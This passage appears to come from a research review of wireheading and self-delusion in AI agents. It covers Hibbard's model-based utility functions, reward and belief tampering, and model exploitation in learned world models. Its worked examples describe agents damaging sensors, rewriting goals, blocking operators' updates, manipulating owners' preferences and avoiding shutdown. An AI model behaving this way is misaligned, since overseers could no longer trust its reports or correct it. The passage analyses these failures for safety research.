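Their counterexample is the utility function *u*(*s*) = *d*(*u*′(*s*)), where *u*′ is some ordinary measure of the inner state and *d* is the agent's own alteration of that measure. This function assigns a number to states, as Hibbard's method requires, but an agent can maximize it by making *d* return 1 for everything. A household robot would have a goal of this type if its designers' specification matched the part of its model that represents the cleanliness reading its camera system will produce. Its model would correctly show that the bedroom was dirty, but a falsified reading would still satisfy its goal.

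Some utility functions fall in between and depend only slightly on the delusion function *d*. If altering *d* can change the utility of an inner state by at most ε, the agent will give up at most ε of real value to tamper with its signal. With ε at 0.02, the robot would accept a small loss of cleanliness for the box but would not abandon the bedroom.

Everitt and Hutter sketch one way to get a small ε. The agent describes the state as a long string of bits, scores every short stretch of the string with the same function, and adds up the scores. Tampering with a camera then changes only the few stretches that describe the camera. The method assumes that the string is laid out somewhat like the real world and that the designers care about all places roughly equally. It might suit a goal such as making people happy wherever they live, but not a goal about one particular bedroom.

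Hibbard told them privately that his model-based functions differ in spirit from their inner-state ones. They reply that a similar argument seems to cover both. Their condition holds in his two examples, since the utility depends on the agent's guess and on *r* or *s*, and never on the box. But this is because the specification refers to the right variable, and designers who cannot read a learned model would have trouble checking that it does.

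### When better information leads to better choices

The premise that accurate estimates help is close to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational agent. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who acts without looking has to choose one action to cover every possible observation. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each observation, and one of their options is to choose the same action every time. In symbols,

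Σ_k max_a *g*(*k*, *a*) ≥ max_a Σ_k *g*(*k*, *a*)

where *g*(*k*, *a*) is the probability of observation *k* times the expected utility of action *a* given *k*. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a version for agents that act step by step on a history.

The cleaning robot benefits from a quick look round the bedroom door because it can skip the trip if the room is clean.

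The gain from looking comes entirely from the choice that follows. Hibbard writes that agents need to "sharpen the probabilities" in his utility equation to maximise utility. This is true in his two examples, where the agent scores by guessing correctly, but not for utility functions in general. Suppose the robot's vacuum motor has failed, so that it can look but not clean. A look has a 31% chance of showing a clean room, which would raise the utility to 1, and a 69% chance of showing a dirty one, which would lower it to 0. The average is 0.31, the same as before the look, so the robot gains nothing from sharper probabilities if it can't act on them.

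Good's theorem also requires that gathering the information use no resources the agent values, so a robot low on battery may reasonably leave its camera off. Looking must also not change the facts in question. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can lower expected utility when the agent's actions alter the probabilities of the states, as they can when other people respond to them. If a child drops crumbs only when the robot is watching, the robot can keep the bedroom cleaner by covering its camera. This differs from the problem that worried Ring and Orseau, because the robot blinds itself to improve the actual state of the room.

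Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a stranger exception. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and you can judge its position only to within one place either way. You can buy a bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, and the correct one pays a dollar. If the hand points at 53, looking tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so "even" seems the better bet, but it loses. The same thing happens at every position, so you would do better not to look. The case depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. It doesn't apply to Hibbard's agent, because the agent's history records exactly which observation it received.

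### Whether the box always hides something

Altering a signal cannot make it more informative. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the statistician David Blackwell's version of this result, which is that garbling an observation cannot raise a Bayesian agent's expected utility in any decision problem. It can leave the utility unchanged, however. For example, an agent loses no information if a box swaps black and white in every camera frame and the agent knows about the swap, or if a box falsifies one camera while a second camera shows the same room.

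The box therefore worsens the agent's estimates only when it removes relevant information that the agent cannot get elsewhere. Playing a fixed picture on the agent's only camera removes such information, and an agent scored on its camera image would choose this kind of delusion.

The agent must also recognise what the box does. If its model wrongly treats the stored picture as a live view, the picture will raise its estimate of the probability that the room is clean. Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model, and adds that an inaccurate one would cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading.

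### Preference or indifference

Hibbard concedes that his argument does not work in a deterministic environment. Once an agent has an accurate model of a world without chance, it can predict everything that matters, and its utility function assigns no extra value to continued observation. In his book, Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly.

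That reply is too general. Randomness in the universe guarantees that an agent will be uncertain about something, but not that the uncertainty will bear on its goal. According to Skyrms, a free observation is worth exactly nothing in two situations: the agent is already certain what it will observe, or it would act the same way whatever it observed. A deterministic world with a known model is an instance of the former. The latter can arise in a world full of chance:

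- The agent cannot affect its goal. A robot whose utility depended only on tomorrow's weather could do nothing with a forecast. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent decisions as diagrams of causes and effects and prove complete a well-known test for which variables in such a diagram can have value of information.
- The agent has already secured its goal. If the robot has sealed the bedroom so well that no dirt can enter, it has no further use for news about the bedroom.
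- The agent has one action that is best in every case. A robot that could clean at no cost would clean every hour without checking first.

The agent is indifferent in these situations. The box does not raise its utility, because the utility still depends on the room, and neither does honest observation. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about Good's theorem, under which an agent may make a free but irrelevant observation but does not have to. This is an improvement on Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which strictly prefers the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. But the planning equations do not determine which option the agent will choose when the two are tied.

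Everitt and Hutter expect an agent that is otherwise indifferent to tampering with a sensor to leave it alone, since tampering takes deliberate effort and the agent could usually do something more useful with its time. But a robot that is certain the bedroom will stay clean has a slight reason to switch off its camera, because the camera uses power. This does no harm if the robot's model is right.

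The danger is that the model may be wrong. Hibbard's agent plans with its single most probable model and treats it as correct. If the model mistakenly implies that the bedroom can never get dirty again, the agent will calculate that looking is worthless, even though looking would expose the mistake. An agent that spread its belief over several models, as AIXI does, would still see some value in checking which one was right, provided the answer could change what it did. In Hibbard's design, the training utility function would give the agent a reason to check, if the designers keep it running after the switch. Some of the agent's honesty would then come from a separate motive to learn rather than from its concern for the bedroom.

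### What the 2012 paper leaves open

Hibbard says that he has demonstrated his approach by examples and has not proved that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The examples are also favourable, because nothing the agent does affects the environment apart from switching the box on or off, and the box leaves the environment itself unchanged. He proves separately, under further assumptions, that an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function. But he warns that nobody can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, because it may make mistakes or fall victim to other agents.

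Proposition 1 shows that a computer can work out the utility function in finite time if the model is a finite program of the kind described above and the matching procedure always stops. At the time, Hibbard knew of no algorithm for finding the most probable model and suggested an approximation. His follow-up paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, gave an algorithm that uses a prior in which each extra bit divides a program's probability by four. A program that just lists the observed history always exists. If it is *n* bits long, it scores 4⁻ⁿ, and every longer program scores less, so the agent only has to check programs of up to *n* bits. There are more than 2ⁿ of these, so the search is impractical for all but the shortest histories.

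The specification is the larger gap. Hibbard describes it as a prior assumption about the environment, and that assumption can be wrong. In the game with the hidden variable, "the environment variable that is not observed" would match nothing if every variable were on a sensor. If two variables were hidden, it would match both, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent that finds no match may fail, or may keep learning in case one appears. The specification may also come to match a different structure as the model changes. He expects designers of advanced agents to know enough about the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to match the intended structures, but neither example tests this, because each uses a one-line description of a world with three variables.

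## Whether the agent would corrupt its own model or goal

A robot with a model-based goal gains nothing from a false picture of the bedroom if it scores the picture with a model that classifies it as false. But the robot keeps learning, and its actions this week affect the model it will have next week. If it scores future outcomes with that later model, it can raise its score by causing the model to be wrong. This is belief tampering, in which an agent manipulates its future beliefs instead of changing what those beliefs are about.

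Hibbard's 2012 equations do not rule this out, because they use the same symbol *h* for the history the agent learned from and for the possible future it is scoring. His two examples avoid the problem because each agent has an adequate model before it switches to its mature goal.

### The leak and the leak sensor

Suppose a pipe is leaking and the robot knows it. The robot's utility is 1 if the pipe is sound at the end of the week and 0 if it still leaks. The robot can attempt a repair, which works 80% of the time, or damage the leak sensor so that it always reads "dry". At the end of the week, the robot relearns its model from the sensor readings, and its log does not include what it did to the sensor. The new model gives a 0.98 probability that the pipe is sound after a run of dry readings, and 0.02 after a run of wet ones.

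If the robot scores the outcomes with its later model, repairing the pipe is worth 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.79. Damaging the sensor is worth 0.98, so the robot damages the sensor. If it scores them with its current model, the repair is worth 0.8 and the damage is worth 0, because the current model predicts that the pipe will keep leaking after the sensor is damaged.

The example works only because the log omits the damage. A model that included the damage would give the dry readings no weight, as with the stored picture of the bedroom. More generally, an ideal Bayesian agent with a complete history cannot expect an action to bias its own later beliefs. Its later probability that the pipe is sound, averaged over what it might observe, equals the probability it now gives to the pipe being sound after the action.

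Real learners fall short of this ideal because they discard data and approximate. Hibbard's agent does too, because it keeps only the most probable program. A short program in which the pipe stopped leaking by itself might be chosen over a longer one that includes the broken sensor. Hibbard also describes work by Orseau and Ring, which concluded that an agent cannot always tell whether its environment has altered its memory. He suggests that an agent could keep cryptographic keys in a small secure memory and use them to check the rest.

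### Scoring futures with the present model

In his book, which he first circulated in 2014, Hibbard separates the two histories with a two-argument utility function:

*u*(*hₘ*, *h*) = proc(λ(*hₘ*))(*h*)

Here *hₘ* is the history the agent has learned from, and λ(*hₘ*) is the model it learned. The procedure "proc" finds the designers' specification in that model and returns a utility function, which the agent applies to a possible future *h*. The planning equations keep *hₘ* fixed while *h* varies, so the agent uses the same model to predict and score each future.

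This removes the robot's reason to damage the leak sensor. When the robot considers the plan, *h* includes the act of damaging the sensor, whatever its log will contain afterwards, and the current model assigns zero probability to the pipe mending itself.

The method still relies on the current model being accurate about the sensor. If a robot's model implied that hitting the sensor repairs the pipe, the robot would hit the sensor. The equation also doesn't specify when the agent should replace *hₘ* with a longer history, which it must do to improve its model.

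### Whether the agent would rewrite its goal

An agent that can edit its own program has a more direct option. It could replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Hibbard addresses this in Proposition 4 of the 2012 paper by letting the agent choose its next policy along with its next action:

π(*h*) = ⟨*a*′, π′⟩

*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · *v*(π′, *ha*′)

After history *h*, policy π chooses an action *a*′ and the policy π′ that the agent will follow next. As before, the value of *ha*′ is an average over the observations that might follow. The agent picks the pair with the highest value, and it keeps its present policy if doing so ties for the highest value. According to the proposition, the agent never changes its policy.

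The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to do strictly better than the original after some observation. But the original policy already picks the best available pair after every observation, so no other policy can do better.

The result holds because *u* in the value equation is always the present utility function. A robot that gave itself a constant score of 1 would have no further reason to repair the pipe, and a leaking pipe scores 0 under its present goal.

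The proposition assumes that the discount rate is constant and that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. In his book, Hibbard also assumes that the agent has enough computing power to evaluate the equations. The most demanding assumption is that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program.

Suppose a robot's goal is for a pipe to be sound. Its repairs work 80% of the time, while a new pipe is certain to be sound. The landlord can read the robot's program and will install a new pipe only if the robot's goal is to keep the rent high. The robot's present goal therefore favours rewriting its program to have the landlord's preferred goal. No physical robot fully meets the assumption that others cannot reach its program, because people and other machines can reach the hardware that stores it.

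Hibbard notes that Proposition 4 also applies to agents whose goals are not model-based. A reward-seeker would keep its utility function too, and would go on preferring the delusion box. The result agrees with earlier arguments by Steve Omohundro, who held that AI systems will try to protect their goals, and by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose "Gödel machine" rewrites itself only after proving that its present utility function favours the change.

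### Tampering with a reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to agents with a reward function, the program that turns information about the state into a reward. It uses causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives a design rules out.

A causal influence diagram uses squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

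The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. With one diamond and three rocks, the most it can receive without changing the reward function is 1. If it first edits the reward function so that rocks count in its favour, it can push in all four objects and receive 4.

The agent gains from this edit because an ordinary reward depends on the reward function in force when it arrives. If Θ stands for the function's parameters, the reward at time *t* is *R*(*Sₜ*; Θₜ), and there is a path from the agent's action through Θₜ to the reward. Under current-reward-function optimisation, which the paper calls current-RF optimisation, an agent deciding at time *k* scores every future state with the function it has at that moment:

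*R*(*Sₜ*; Θₖ)

The current function assigns a value of 1 − 3 = −2 to a goal area with one diamond and three rocks, so the agent no longer gains from the edit. The paper traces the idea to several earlier authors, including Dewey and Schmidhuber.

Current-RF optimisation protects the reward function but not its inputs. An agent could leave the function alone and paint the rocks to look like diamonds. The reward could instead depend on the agent's whole history, which would include the painting, but designers would then need a function that interprets long histories correctly. It could also depend on the agent's belief about the hidden state, which is close to Hibbard's proposal. A belief is easier to score than a history, but the agent might then tamper with the process that forms its beliefs. Scoring futures with the present belief-forming process would remove the gain from tampering, as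 the two-argument function does in the leak example.

The diagrams also give a more general version of Hibbard's argument for honest observation. If something affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. This is true of the leak sensor when the robot uses its present model to score the pipe itself. The robot might clean the sensor or move it closer to the pipe, but it has no reward-based reason to falsify the reading.

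These results depend on the arrows in the diagram being correct. They also assume that the agent pursues the objective it has been given, which a trained network may not do, as Turner's argument shows.

### The cost of judging by the present goal

Hibbard explains that an agent cannot judge a better prediction model by looking ahead with its old one. It has to learn the better model by looking back at its history, so he makes learning a fixed part of the agent's definition instead of an action it chooses. But the goal is computed from the model, so it has to change when the model improves, and the change may score badly under the agent's present goal.

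Suppose the robot's model does not represent the inside of the walls, so the specification "no leaks" covers only visible water. An update next week will add the inside of the walls to the model. The robot expects to prevent visible leaks on 95% of days if its goal stays the same, and on 85% if it has to divide its time between visible and hidden leaks. Its designers care about both kinds, and would get a dry house on 80% of days with the update and 40% without it. But the robot's present goal counts only visible leaks, so the update would lower its expected success by 10 percentage points. By that goal, the robot should block the update if doing so would lower its expected success by less than that.

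Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He warns that such an agent might remove the updates from its own program, in which case its goal would never get closer to what the designers meant. In an email to the researcher Benja Fallenstein, Hibbard (2015) treats Armstrong's "motivated value selection" as one case of the problem and quotes Armstrong's description of it as "a conflict between agents learning their future values and following their current values".

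This conflict matters for corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction from its operators. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* counts preventing an update to the reward function as a form of tampering. An agent that uses current-RF optimisation has no reason to give itself an easier reward function, but it may have a reason to stop its operators from giving it a better one if it foresees that its later self will act on the new function.

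One way to remove an agent's reason to block updates to its goal is to have it plan as if its later selves will keep its present goal. It then expects no loss from an update. But it also has no reason to keep updates possible, and might, for example, unplug the update cable because the cable is in the way of the vacuum.

Another approach is to write the updating into the goal, as Dewey did with his mixture of utility functions. Hibbard observes that this mixture is a single, unchanging function of the history. An agent that maximises it has no reason to resist learning, but if the rule for interpreting evidence is poor, the agent again has a motive to ask leading questions. Scoring by the present goal can therefore give an agent a motive to resist correction, while scoring by the goal it will have learned can give it a motive to manipulate the correction.

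Hibbard's book also proposes finishing the learning before the agent acts. A first-stage agent only builds a model and reports it. It learns from the actions of many separate surrogate agents, each of which talks to one person, so that none of them can build a model of society. The history is already complete when the first-stage agent computes its model, so a false report could not improve its score. A second agent then acts on the finished model. The designers can decide how long the first stage lasts, but the fixed model gradually goes out of date.

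### Learning a goal without steering the evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent meant to learn its goal without having a motive to steer what it learns. The agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It assigns a probability *C*(*u*) to each candidate function and predicts the reward it will observe in each state with a distribution *B*(*r* | *s*).

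The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that can either keep a game level or lose it. Both candidate functions assign 0 to a level game. The more likely one, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the other assigns +1. Without further restrictions, the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1. Only the less likely function assigns 1 to a loss, so the agent becomes certain that this function is the true one and that its loss is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent of this kind chooses exactly as a reward-seeker would.

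They therefore allow only "consistency-preserving" actions. For every state *s* that an action might lead to, and every reward *r*, the action must satisfy

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

where *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the true utility of *s* is *r*. After a loss with the sensor set to 1, the agent is certain to read a reward of 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to a loss really being worth 1. The condition rules the action out.

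For the actions that remain, the agent's average later belief about the utility function equals its present belief, a property that the paper relates to a principle of Armstrong's. The value of an action becomes

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ Σᵤ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *C*(*u*) · *u*(*s*)

A level game is then worth 0 and a loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent plays on. It can still learn from the reward it receives, but it cannot take what it expects to learn into account when choosing an action.

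The designers don't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering or understand how the agent represents states, but they must make *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensors are intact, and at least one action must be permitted. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter list longer interactions and corrigibility among the open problems.

They tested the design on a toy problem with five underlying states and four versions of the reward signal: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward-seeker always chose the signal stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out *C* from two states that the experimenters knew to be intact, and in most settings the condition allowed it to choose only options with an intact signal. Both agents could move straight to any state, so the experiment checks the calculation but provides little evidence of how the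 method would work in a realistic environment.

### Agents that model their own values

Hibbard took another approach to the same conflict. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, describes agents that learn to predict their own value calculations. His starting point is that an agent with limited computing power cannot simulate what it would work out with more. It can, however, look back and compute how well things went after each of its past actions:

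*ovₜ*(*i*) = Σⱼ γ^(*j*−*i*) · *u*(*hⱼ*) / (1 − γ^(*t*−*i*+1))

The sum runs from the time *i* of the action to the present time *t*, and the denominator scales the sum up to the value of an endless future. With γ = 0.5 and utilities of 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 1.25 and the scaled value is about 1.43, compared with 2 for a perfect future. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations, learns one model of the combined record, and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

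Fallenstein illustrated the idea with an agent whose average score rises each time it upgrades its hardware. The agent can predict that another upgrade will help, even though it cannot simulate the larger machine. In his reply, Hibbard claims that the agent can learn to predict every element of its own definition, including changes to its model and utility function. It would then treat these changes as one more influence on the values it predicts, and would not have to judge them by its present goal.

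The problem is harder when an agent's utility comes from the ratings of people in its model. Hibbard points out that using people's values as they evolve gives the agent a reason to make people easier to please. If every calculation uses their values from the same moment, the agent no longer has that reason, but it has a motive to prevent its utility definition from being updated to use a later moment.

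He chooses evolving values and adds a penalty. To assess an action, the agent compares two ratings of the events that followed, one by people as they were just before the action and one by people as they were at a later time. It uses its model from before the action for both ratings, so any difference comes from a change in the people. If the ratings have gone up, the action gets a value of 0. His strictest condition allows no increase at any later time, and a looser one requires only that the average change is not positive.

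Suppose the robot leaves the leak alone and persuades its owner to like damp kitchens. The owner would have rated the damp kitchen 0.2 before the conversation and rates it 0.7 afterwards, so the test gives the conversation a value of 0. But an honest explanation that the puddle is harmless might raise the rating just as much, and the test would give that a value of 0 too.

The penalty also applies to past actions, so it prevents future manipulation only if the agent's model generalises correctly from past actions to future ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

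### Universal agents with other goals

Theorists still study agents like AIXI whose goals are not reward signals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. They list Hibbard's 2012 paper among the earlier proposals. One of their reasons is that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so designers may want to specify the goal separately. A discounted sum of two-argument utilities fits their definition if the utilities are bounded and the learned model stays fixed.

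Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing observations, so the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to less than 1. Replacing rewards with a more general goal exposes the question of how to interpret the missing probability. One interpretation is that it is the chance that the agent dies.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action safely gives a reward of 1 and another gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The value is calculated with no reward after the history ends. With an arbitrary utility function, the designers have to specify the value of an unfinished history.

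The alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter compute expected utility under this reading with a Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. Here, that means assuming the worst continuation. The usual reward calculation is a special case. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death.

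For a household robot, the death reading would require assigning a value to histories in which someone switches it off while the pipe is still leaking. A low value would give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, and a high value would give it a reason to get itself switched off.

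## Self-deception in trained systems

The agents in the previous sections are mostly idealised, but some real systems that plan with learned models, imitate experts or write software act as if they had fooled themselves. Some choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong, others take their own outputs as evidence about the world, and others change the test that scores their work. These failures have different causes, and only changing the test closely resembles the delusion box.

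### Plans that exploit errors in the model

In model exploitation, an agent chooses plans that score well only because its learned model is wrong about them. The agent needs no motive to deceive itself, because searching for the highest-scoring plan also favours plans that the model overrates.

Suppose a cleaning robot uses its model to estimate the value of each plan and picks the plan with the highest estimate. Every plan is actually worth 60 points, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the robot compares ten plans, the highest estimate will average about 75, which is 1.5 standard deviations too high. If it compares 1,000 plans, the highest estimate will average about 92, which is 3.2 standard deviations too high.

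Searching does help if some plans are better than others. Suppose the true values also vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of ten plans then has, on average, an estimate of 82 and a true value of 71. For the best-looking of 1,000 plans, the figures are 106 and 83. The longer search finds a better plan, but the overestimate grows from 11 points to 23. A robot that knew how large its errors tend to be could correct for this by moving every estimate halfway towards 60.

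A learned model makes this correction difficult because its errors vary in size. They tend to be largest in situations unlike the training data, and a search can lead the agent to those situations.

Ha and Schmidhuber reported an early case in *World Models* (2018), using the video game Doom. In their version, the player dodges fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. One neural network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside this model.

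In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the monsters in the learned model from firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the model's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

Their remedy was to make the learned model less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how random its predictions are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games:

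| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. This result is stronger evidence of a bad model than of exploitation by the controller, since the model's monsters failed to fire no matter what the controller did. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the controllers in the real game.

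### How far an imperfect model can be trusted

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by comparing how two models rank policies. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real environment and *J*′(π) its expected return in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *J*′(π′) > *J*′(π)

For example, the robot's model might predict better results from cleaning the corridor before the bedroom, when the opposite order would actually work better. The definition has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking, but with two models of the world instead of two reward functions.

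The paper proves that if an agent can choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, an imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or rates them all the same. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety, although in that case an imperfect but unhackable substitute for a reward function nearly always exists.

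These theorems show that a mistaken ranking exists somewhere, but not that an agent will find it or that it will do much harm. The paper therefore defines a relaxed form of exploitation, with a tolerance ε, and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid it.

Short horizons help because errors build up over an imagined future. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the error when each step adds a small error to the predicted state and earlier errors neither grow nor shrink. Without discounting, the possible error in the total return then grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 0.01 to the state error, and the reward error equals the state error, the return could be off by about 0.5 after ten steps and about 50 after a hundred.

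*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. When the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, the agent's predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent may not be exploiting its model, and suggests that the short horizon and the replanning are the reason. It also warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

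Another remedy is to penalise plans that the model is unsure about. Engineers train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty

Suppose one cleaning plan has a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.4, while another has a predicted reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With λ = 1, their penalised rewards are 0.5 and 0.65, so the robot picks the second, more familiar plan. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.7 and 0.675, so it picks the first, riskier plan.

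*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a penalty with a learned model of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the agent earned more reward in the learned model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced both the uncertainty and the reward in the learned model, and brought that reward closer to what the agent earned in a separate simulator. A smaller gap makes the predictions more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily mean the robot walks better. The penalty also can't help when all the models make the same mistake and therefore agree.

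Errors do less damage if they are random each time. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero-mean reward noise leaves a simple policy-gradient update correct on average. The noise adds variance, which more imagined attempts reduce. But if a model always predicts that fireballs will go out when the player moves a certain way, it makes the same error on every attempt, so more attempts don't average it out.

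Model exploitation is an error that optimisation makes worse. The Doom controller did not falsify anything, and it received true observations of fireballs as soon as it played the real game. A model-based utility function would not have prevented the exploitation, because it calculates its score from the same faulty model that makes the predictions. Hibbard's agent would be especially vulnerable because it plans with a single model, so it cannot detect errors by comparing the predictions of several models.

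### Outputs mistaken for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a different failure that they also call self-delusion. Sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, can act by doing what they predict an expert would do next. The failure occurs when a model treats its own action as if an expert had chosen it.

Their example has a prize in one of two boxes and a frog in the other. The same problem arises with two doors. Suppose dirt is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. Someone tells an expert which it is, and the expert always opens the correct door. A model learns from records that show which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

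While the model is only predicting the expert, Bayes' rule gives the right answer:

P(dirt on left | opens left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now a robot uses this model to act. Nobody has told it where the dirt is, so the model gives each door a probability of ½, and the robot happens to pick the left one. If it conditions on this choice as it would on an expert's, it becomes certain that the dirt is on the left. It would have become just as certain that the dirt was on the right if it had picked the right-hand door.

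The robot should treat its choice as an intervention. Causal theorists write this as do(left), which means that something other than the expert's knowledge determined the action. The choice then carries no information about the dirt:

P(dirt on left | do(left)) = P(dirt on left) = ½

The robot still learns where the dirt is when it looks behind the door.

Repeated choices can strengthen the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model picks machine 3 and treats that choice as the expert's, the model's odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other given machine, rise sixfold. If the machine then fails to pay out, the odds fall by a factor of three, so each losing pick still doubles them.

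In one run of 20 rounds, the model picked machine 3 nineteen times and won five times in total, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In three other runs, the model treated its actions as interventions, and each time it chose machine 1 at least eight times in its last ten choices. Six runs are only an illustration, but their results match the calculation.

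Hibbard's equations avoid this mistake because they treat actions as inputs and assign them no probability. Ortega and colleagues point out that treating actions this way is standard in reinforcement learning and control. The mistake becomes possible when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a language model does with text.

Ortega and colleagues also suggest a way to train sequence models to avoid self-deception. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what they would have done in the same situation. Training penalises the model more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. This method needs an expert available during training, and Ortega and colleagues leave open how to do the same with recordings alone.

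### Tests on sequence and language models

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tried another remedy, training a model on the results of its own actions. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches. Ten of the switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change. A small neural network learned from experts who always knew the full code, so it learned to predict that the padlock opens after a player has set the last switches, and it predicted this even when it had only guessed their settings.

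Douglas and colleagues measured delusion by how far the network's predicted chance of success was from the true one. This measure fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the network on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The network found the code about as often as before, in 17.1% of games compared with 16.3%. It still had to guess the last five settings, but it no longer predicted success when it did. Developers also train language models on their own outputs to turn them into assistants, and Douglas and colleagues think this may reduce delusions in the same way.

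Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested language models in a setup close to the two-door example. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer and sometimes adding advice from a made-up second model. Without advice, the repeated question gave Gemma no new information. Its confidence was then almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden, but too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could see that answer.

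Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Simple copying does not explain this difference, because in an easier task where the experimenters replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. General resistance to advice does not explain it either. When the first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, Gemma's confidence moved 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

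Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The experimenters put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns and checked whether the model added correctly in turn 100, starting from whatever total it had. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct record but still got worse after a faulty one.

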